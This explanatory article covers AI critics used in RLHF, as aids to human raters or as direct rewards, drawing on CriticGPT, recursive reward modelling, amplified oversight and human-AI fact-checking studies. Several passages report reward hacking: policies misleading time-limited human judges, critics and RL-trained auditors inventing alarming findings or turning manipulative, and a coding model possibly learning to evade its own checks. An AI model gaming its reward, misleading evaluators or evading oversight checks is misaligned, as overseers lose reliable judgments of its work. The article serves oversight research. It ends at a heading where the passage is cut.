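# AI critics as advisers to human judges and as direct reward signals

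## What is an AI critic, and where can it sit in training?

An AI critic is a language model that evaluates another model's output in words, with a score, or both. Developers use critics to train chatbots and coding assistants because this training requires judging far more answers than people have time to read. A critic can sit in two places in training. In the advisory arrangement, it points out faults to a person, who decides how good the output is, and that decision becomes the training label. In the direct arrangement, the critic's verdict becomes the reward, without a person judging each output.

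The word "critic" already had a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. "Actor-critic" algorithms pair the model that acts with a second network, the critic, which makes training updates steadier by estimating how much reward the model can expect from its current position. An AI critic, in the sense used here, is a model that checks answers.

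### From human comparisons to a reward

The policy is the model that developers are training. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y and produces one of them. The reward is a number assigned to that answer, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. In chess, the result of the game can serve as the reward, but a request for readable code or sensible advice has no such built-in result, so developers have to construct a reward.

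Developers often build the reward signal from human comparisons, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

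Developers then fit a reward model to a large collection of such choices. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). The standard assumption, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

People are equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and they pick an answer that leads by two points about 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

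In the last stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm pushes the policy towards answers that scored well. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates.

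That failure is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common example, in which a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target over and over because hitting targets earned reward. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

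### One hidden bug, two routes

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a critic reviewing a coding answer. The prompt asked for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer used the built-in function startswith() to check whether the file's path started with the directory's name. The code reads well and handles ordinary requests correctly. But the check also accepts "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt", which starts with "/safedir" but is outside the directory, and a symbolic link inside the directory can lead to a file outside it. CriticGPT, a critic trained by these OpenAI researchers, identified both flaws and recommended a safer function.

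Call the request x, the answer y and the written critique k. In the direct arrangement, the reward is C(x, y), the critic's score for the answer, say from 0 to 10. If the critic spots the hole in the startswith() check, it might return a 2, and training makes the policy less likely to guard directories this way. If it misses the hole and returns a 9, training makes the policy more likely to use the check, and no person is there to object. Developers can give the critic a written set of principles to judge by, as in constitutional AI, but its score is still the reward.

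In the advisory arrangement, the label is H(x, y, k), the decision a person makes after reading the critique. The decision may be a rating, or a choice between two answers that each come with a critique. The person can test the comment by running the function on "/safedir_backup", reject it if it is wrong, or notice something the critic missed. They can also accept the comment without checking it. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts the AI's view but their own unaided judgement would have been right.

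How much the person has to correct depends on the task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers let through only about 1% of programs with a planted bug, but they rejected 14 to 16% of programs that an audit had confirmed as correct. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviewers missed more than 20% of bugs that people had found and fixed in real repositories. They did worst on minor bugs and on bugs that only show when you read distant parts of the code together.

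The two positions also call for different critics. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for programmers, and they advise against using the same checker as the training reward. In training they want to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept an over-sensitive checker. A human reader has limited patience, so the reviewer should raise a point only when

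P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

comes out well. They also worry that a policy which has learned to please the training checker may write over-cautious or stylised code that is harder to review afterwards. This is a design judgement from practice: they report no experiment that compares one shared checker with two separate ones. Their readers are also programmers at work, whereas a rater's decision feeds back into training, though both have only so much attention to spend.

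### The policy faces a machine scorer either way

Even when a critic is advisory, a person usually doesn't score each answer during training, because reinforcement learning requires scores for more new answers than people can read. The policy instead learns from the scores of an automatic proxy for the human judge. Wen and colleagues therefore separate three quantities that discussions of RLHF often conflate: whether the answer is correct, what a person with limited time thinks of it, and what score the proxy gives it.

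Giving the raters a critic does not change this. Developers collect a batch of labels H(x, y, k), fit a reward model to them, and train the policy on r(x, y). In this standard design, the reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no critique. To score the file-opening function correctly, it must have learned from the assisted labels that checks of this kind are unsafe. If it has learned a cruder pattern, such as that answers with many comments about security tend to do well, the policy can exploit that pattern however careful the raters were. The arrangements therefore differ in who sets the labels, how many labels there are, and how often developers renew them.

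Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Scattered errors largely cancel out when a reward model averages over many labels. Errors that always point the same way survive the averaging, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A critic that only advises raters can also introduce such errors, because if it misleads every rater in the same direction, its bias enters the human labels. McAleese and colleagues give this as a reason why better bug-catching might not produce a better policy.

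AI critics can supply many more labels than humans, mostly because their labels are cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. At those prices, $10,000 buys at most about 10,000 human labels, but more than a million AI labels.

Renewal matters because a policy in training keeps producing kinds of answer that nobody has labelled yet. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the actual game plummeted. If people keep labelling the agent's latest behaviour, they can mark down behaviour that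 exploits the reward model, and the reward model can learn to penalise it. A critic in the direct position scores each new answer as it appears, so its labels are always fresh, but if developers leave the critic unchanged, any blind spot it has at the start of training will remain throughout.

### Why human judges need help

When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers can use that check as the reward, without a critic. Otherwise they depend on someone noticing errors, and people often miss them, even when they are paid and take their time. McAleese and colleagues had contractors with a median of five years' Python experience review answers containing deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer but caught substantially fewer bugs than the AI critics did. The researchers attributed this mainly to people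 writing shorter reviews, sometimes not knowing the software library involved, and facing some bugs that were hard to see.

Results are worse when judges have less time. Wen and colleagues gave computing students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them write tests and run the code. The students were wrong 31% of the time on programs the model wrote before RLHF, and 46% of the time on programs it wrote afterwards. This rise is the paper's main result, but it is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut off about a third of the programming prompts. In the paper's companion experiment on reading comprehension, it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one version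 of that experiment, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. Their objections mostly don't affect the 31% error rate, which is high enough to justify giving judges assistance.

Workload pushes in the same direction. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the thinner reviewing did no visible harm during the study period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in about 2,100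 open-source repositories left fewer comments per thousand lines of code as evidence of AI use grew.

Even an unhurried reader would miss some flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-made research are likely to be harder to spot than human errors, partly because they do not resemble the mistakes reviewers are used to, and partly because training on human approval favours work that looks correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that showing people more of how the AI reached its answer helped little. Twelve employees of a technology firm used a web-browsing agent with a full record of its steps. On a question about whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. A redesigned display helped another twelve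 people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. These studies are very small, but they suggest that reviewers need help locating the flaw as well as a better view of the work.

### Recursive reward modelling and amplified oversight

In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind described recursive reward modelling, in which one trained model helps people judge the next. People first train an agent A₁ from their own unassisted feedback. At each later step k, Aₖ₋₁ helps them evaluate the work of Aₖ, and their assisted feedback trains Aₖ. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every reward would be too slow, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than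 writing the novel, and people can train the helpers by reward modelling too.

The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory: finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, which take no effort to answer, but suggest asking for an explanation and evaluating that. OpenAI's code reviewer gives some practical support. Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught a large share of known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. However, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as they reduced its computation, and the test covered only faults that people had already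 confirmed.

Even if evaluation is easier, the recursion can go wrong when people divide up the judging and leave some aspect of the work without a helper to check it. The next agent may then optimise that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one helper would grow into larger ones in the agent it helps to train, and few experiments have gone far enough to tell. McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and do not know when a second would be worth adding.

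Google DeepMind's more recent name for the goal is amplified oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for human feedback on an AI's output to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. They imagine an AI drafting a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. For cases where people cannot tell whether the critique is sound, Shah and colleagues propose debate, in which two AIs point out flaws in each other's answers to a judge.

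The same paper warns that a persuasive explanation may lead raters to defer to the assistant every time, which would remove the benefit of having raters. Its methods generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but allow them to delegate parts of the judgement as trust in the AI grows. Shah and colleagues leave open what form the human part should take.

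## How are critics built to advise people, and what do they find?

OpenAI tested AI critiques as an aid to human judges in 2022, when its models still wrote less helpful critiques than people did. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) chose a modest task, summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. In one example, a story's king turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed him in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game. The researchers trained a model to write both summaries and critiques by imitating examples from human labellers. They used no reinforcement learning, so this critic had no reward to exploit.

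They then asked labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted labellers listed about 50% more faults. Minor faults made up the largest part of the increase, but the number of serious ones rose too. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

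A labeller who reads eight complaints may adopt some that are wrong, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Labellers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and assisted labellers found it 45% of the time. The writers of these summaries also judged the other criticisms on the lists, accepting 71% of those from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. Assistance therefore produced more correct criticisms with almost no loss of accuracy.

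Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to fault. This suggests critics may keep up with the models they check, but the trend was less consistent on the paper's artificial tasks. Summaries are also easy to judge, taking labellers about ten minutes each, so a critic had limited room to help.

### Does a model write down every flaw it can detect?

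An adviser that detects a flaw but leaves it out of the critique is of little use to a judge. Saunders and colleagues looked for such omissions. They had also trained their model to answer a yes-or-no question, whether a summary contains any flaw, and the probability it gives to "yes" works as a flaw detector. They compared the detector with the critiques by using each to choose between two summaries of the same text:

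1. With the detector, they kept the summary that it rated less likely to be flawed.
2. With the critiques, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and they kept the summary with the less serious fault.

The detector did better than the critiques at picking good summaries, so the model is responding to something that its critiques don't convey. This gap did not shrink as the models grew. The same gap appeared on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better than the detector on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

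In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI took the result on summaries as a sign that models know about some problems they can't or don't articulate. The evidence doesn't quite show this because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a detector can do well without locating any particular flaw, for instance by recognising the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries.

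Later work at OpenAI also found the opposite failure, in which a detector can miss a flaw that a written critique catches. McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to tell code with an inserted bug from untouched code. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT applied the idea to code and added reinforcement learning, rewarding the critic based on people's ratings of its critiques. Raters who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily tell a correct critique from one that only sounds plausible, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert the bugs.

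Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should have returned several separate empty lists instead returned the same list several times, so changing one would change them all. The contractors described each bug as if they had spotted it in a code review, then tested it on an existing critic. If the critic caught the bug too easily, they made it harder to find. They aimed for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

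The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from AI models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Because they had inserted the bug themselves, they could easily see which critiques caught it.

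The researchers then used ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. They fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and trained the critic against it. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this is because raters agree less when they have no known bug to look for.

Training on inserted bugs also taught the critic to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. The critic became cautious as well. Its claims were more often right, but it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

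A search at the time of use makes up for this. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the answer, with a comment on each. The search forces the critic to quote and comment on further passages, draws 28 samples for each answer, and keeps the critique with the highest value of

score = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a length bonus that developers set by hand. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two comments and 0.4 to a critique with five. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. With λ at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. A higher λ brings in more real bugs and more invented ones, so developers can choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic. The standard setting gives about four comments per answer.

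The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training labels. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole cycle of labelling and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

On code with inserted bugs, raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught far more of the bugs than the contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to review code. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT without that model's specialised training data. But this test favours CriticGPT, which was trained on the same kind of bugs.

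McAleese and colleagues therefore ran a second test on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, so the "63%" in accounts of CriticGPT can refer to either comparison. The paper's abstract uses the figure for the comparison with humans, whereas OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) uses it for the comparison with ChatGPT.

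This second test is also biased, because contractors had already noticed every one of these mistakes during ordinary labelling. The mistakes were therefore easier to spot and less serious than the inserted ones. The test can't measure how well the critic finds natural bugs that people miss, which are the bugs judges most need help with. The human critiques came from typical contractors, and the researchers expect that some people could outperform the models.

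CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks far more often than the human contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. In its review of the file-opening function, it also complained that the function opened files only for reading and printed its error messages. The researchers note that it overstated how serious these issues were. Throughout the project, they found that critiques with more claims were more likely to identify a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

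### Did people and CriticGPT together beat CriticGPT alone?

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors start from a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments, or add new ones. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but they contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's.

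McAleese and colleagues write that the teams moved beyond the frontier of what the model could do alone. This seems to conflict with *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), which cites the same paper as a case in which the team did not outperform the AI alone.

The two groups are using different measures. The frontier is a curve that plots CriticGPT's thoroughness against its ability to avoid false claims as developers vary λ. The team lies beyond the curve because it made fewer false claims than the critic did at any setting with similar thoroughness. But the team was no more thorough than the critic alone, and its critiques did no better on overall preference. Raters preferred the team's critiques to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the critic's. Under the formula the researchers use to turn preferences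 into ratings, these figures imply that the critic would beat the team about 53% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

So Jain and colleagues are right if critics are judged by one overall score, and McAleese and colleagues are right if false claims count separately. There is a good case for counting them separately when the critiques inform training labels, because a missed bug leads a rater to overrate a bad answer, an invented bug leads a rater to mark down a good one, and the policy learns from both mistakes. However, a contractor who mainly deletes comments is filtering the critic's output, and a better critic might do that itself. The team keeps its advantage only while the critic makes false claims that contractors can recognise.

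### Do better critiques lead to better ratings?

Most of this evidence is about written critiques, which the reward model normally doesn't receive, so assistance improves training only if it also improves the person's rating or choice. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT conflates better critiques with better ratings or choices. OpenAI states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but the figure is the share of cases in which another trainer preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help.

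Critiques change people's ratings. In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted labellers criticised 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7, while labellers assisted by critiques criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The researchers had no independent measure of summary quality, so the lower ratings could reflect either better judgement or the effect of reading eight critiques.

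McAleese and colleagues ran a related check on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of cases, this reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of the answers weren't code, so the critic was useful outside the area it had trained on. But the reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, which would raise their figure even if reading the critique made no difference. The researchers also couldn't establish which second opinions were correct. OpenAI concedes that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about bugs that don't exist. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI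 Safety*, Voudouris, Africa and colleagues (2026) found that assisted raters corrected the AI's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose.

In one experiment, described in an appendix, McAleese and colleagues did compare people's choices with a known right answer. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to each problem to find a correct one, while the critic had only one attempt at finding what was wrong. They also used an early critic without the search, so a stronger one might help. This is still the paper's most direct test of the decisions that RLHF relies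 on. The researchers didn't train a policy on assisted labels because it would have cost too much, so they assume that catching more bugs will lead to a better policy.

A much larger, randomised trial took place in peer review. For its 2025 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, selected about half of its 44,831 reviews at random to receive AI feedback. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built the system, which they describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Their critic commented on the reviews rather than the papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague objections more specific, pointed them to passages in the paper that already answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Two models drafted the suggestions, a third merged them, and a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones to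 avoid annoying the reviewers. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The researchers estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the nearly 70,000 suggestions. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The sample contained only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so this comparison measures how much the feedback helped those who used it.

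The reviews became clearer, but the scores and decisions stayed much the same. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Nor did the acceptance rate, which was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others. This is partly by design, since the system raised no new objections and did not see the scores.

### Critics can game their own reward

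A critic trained with reinforcement learning can hack its reward like any other policy. CriticGPT's reward model predicts how raters will judge a critique, so a critique that impresses raters without being right can get a high score. Inserting bugs on purpose limits this, because the rater then knows at least one bug the critique should find. It helps less when a critique identifies that bug but also makes false claims.

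Rosu and Wang's post on Anthropic's research blog, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows how badly this can go. An auditor is a critic that examines a whole model rather than one answer. It converses with the model over many turns, looks for worrying behaviour, and reports what it finds. Developers use such auditors to evaluate models before release. Rosu and Wang first had their auditor examine ordinary production models, and gave it a higher reward the more concerning its findings were. They also tried it on models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour, with full reward for finding the behaviour and none otherwise.

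Auditors learned to hack both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. The first reward produced auditors that pressured the model for a confession or failed outright, and the second produced aggressive and manipulative ones. A developer who relied on such an auditor might delay a harmless model or start ignoring the auditor's warnings.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, instead of scoring each one separately. They also added harmless models with nothing hidden in them, which made up half of the training cases in their best version. The comparisons made the reward harder to hack, but keeping the auditor's false alarms low also required the harmless cases.

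They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 in this way and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Haiku scored 72.7 on audit quality, against 68.0 for Opus. Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying how a question was framed and comparing the model's responses. It was also effective on models that had acquired their hidden behaviour through training instead of instructions, a kind it had not encountered before.

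Comparison probably helps because both investigations concern the same model. When each report is scored separately for how alarming it is, a report can score high even if nothing is wrong. In a comparison, a dramatic report wins only if the judge finds it more convincing than a sober one, though the judge still has to be able to tell evidence from drama. CriticGPT's raters also compared critiques side by side, because people rate more consistently that way.

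CriticGPT's training had no close equivalent of the harmless cases. Most of its examples contained an inserted bug, and the rest were unedited but not necessarily correct. McAleese and colleagues describe its rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks as still quite high. A shortage of code known to be correct may be one reason, though they did not test this.

### False alarms and missed bugs in everyday use

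Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT influenced the methods behind their code reviewer for programmers but wasn't suitable for deployment, because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation, whereas their reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code. When they gave GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Better information can therefore improve a critic's coverage while reducing its false claims, despite the usual trade-off between the two.

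Developers still have to choose how much the reviewer should report. Trębacz and colleagues explain in a talk that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue produces a long list with many wrong items, while asking only for serious bugs that the programmer would certainly fix produces a more reliable list that leaves more out. OpenAI chose the shorter list for its programmers.

Developers can give extra information about the task to the automatic checks that supply rewards during training. A reviewer in everyday use has to work out what the programmer intended, often from an incomplete description, so it is more likely to object to something the programmer did on purpose. This is another reason to keep the checks and the reviewer separate, though Trębacz and colleagues also monitor how well the reviewer grades the code that their models write.

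By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a revision, compared with 53% on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code.

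These figures are weak evidence for that. A revision shows that someone thought a comment worth acting on, often with Codex's help, but not that the bug was real, and the figures exclude bugs the reviewer missed. Missed bugs are a particular concern because the same model writes and reviews the code, so writer and reviewer may share blind spots. The researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this directly.

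They also report, without giving numbers, that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. They call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A shorter list of comments makes that mistake more serious, since a reviewer that comments only when it is fairly sure will leave out some bugs it might otherwise have mentioned.

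## When does a person add anything to the AI's verdict?

A person who has the last word can correct an AI judge's errors, but can also overturn verdicts that were right. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. The person corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share d of its correct verdicts. Then

team accuracy − AI accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × d

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who corrects half of its errors raises accuracy by five points. But if the same person also overturns 6% of its correct verdicts, accuracy falls by 5.4 points, which more than cancels the gain. As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to overturn. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended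 to beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone.

A human judge is therefore useful under fairly narrow conditions. The person's errors have to differ from the AI's, or both will miss the same things. The person needs a reliable signal of when the AI is unsure, so that they can judge only those cases. They also have to be able to check any advice they get, because otherwise they can't tell good advice from bad.

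### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. Trained fact-checkers labeled 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers then compared an AI judge with ordinary raters hired online.

The AI judge was a Gemini model that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, copy out relevant quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

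The AI judge was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. A majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI's accuracy.

The researchers then combined the AI's verdicts with the raters' votes, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the raters' majority vote otherwise. The raters decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%, so using the majority vote got about 30 more of them right. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

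The gain depends on two properties of this task. The AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and the sentences that were hard for the AI were not as hard for people. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to inflate the gain, but a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

### What should the person see?

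Jain and colleagues next asked whether AI advice could help people on the sentences where the AI was less accurate than they were. They set up ten conditions, with separate groups of about 72 raters:

- One group worked without assistance.
- One saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results plus the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.
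- One read two full AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

All the assisted groups received warnings that the AI could be wrong. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
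| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper doesn't state the 45%, but its other figures imply it. The AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters a lot when correct and hurt them about as much when wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The losses reflect over-reliance, since raters working alone would have correctly judged many of the sentences the AI got wrong.

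Showing only the quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that this display keeps the information the AI gathered and removes its conclusions. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be accurate and relevant even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters still had to work out what the quotations showed. When raters see reasoning that ends in a verdict, the AI has already interpreted the evidence for them, and on these sentences it often did so badly.

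The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The drop in accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was highly significant. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which would not pass a standard correction for comparing nine displays with the baseline. Quotations also didn't significantly outperform most of the other displays. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, though the effect was close to significant.

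Showing raters both sides of the argument prevented over-reliance but removed the benefit of good advice. They scored 64.9%, slightly below raters with no help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

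To measure the full effect of evidence, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the paper's best result, compared with 89.3% when the raters worked without assistance.

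The unassisted figure comes from the first round of the study and the other from the later round, which was open to people who had already taken part. Some of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

A final round, in which the researchers ran the assisted and unassisted groups together, supports that suspicion. By then, unassisted individuals from the same pool scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters shown evidence. The full display, which included the AI's confidence, now lowered people's accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

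The most likely explanation is that experienced raters had learned to find and interpret the evidence themselves, so they now got little from the AI's quotations. Its conclusions could still mislead them. Routing continued to help because it didn't rely on advice. It only required people to be better than the AI on the sentences the AI found difficult, and they improved further with practice.

Paying for accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, unassisted raters offered this bonus scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it, and evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

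For developers who use critics to improve training labels, this means a display tested on new raters may be useless or harmful a few months later. Every form of assistance in the study also increased the time raters spent on each sentence.

### When confidence doesn't find the useful cases

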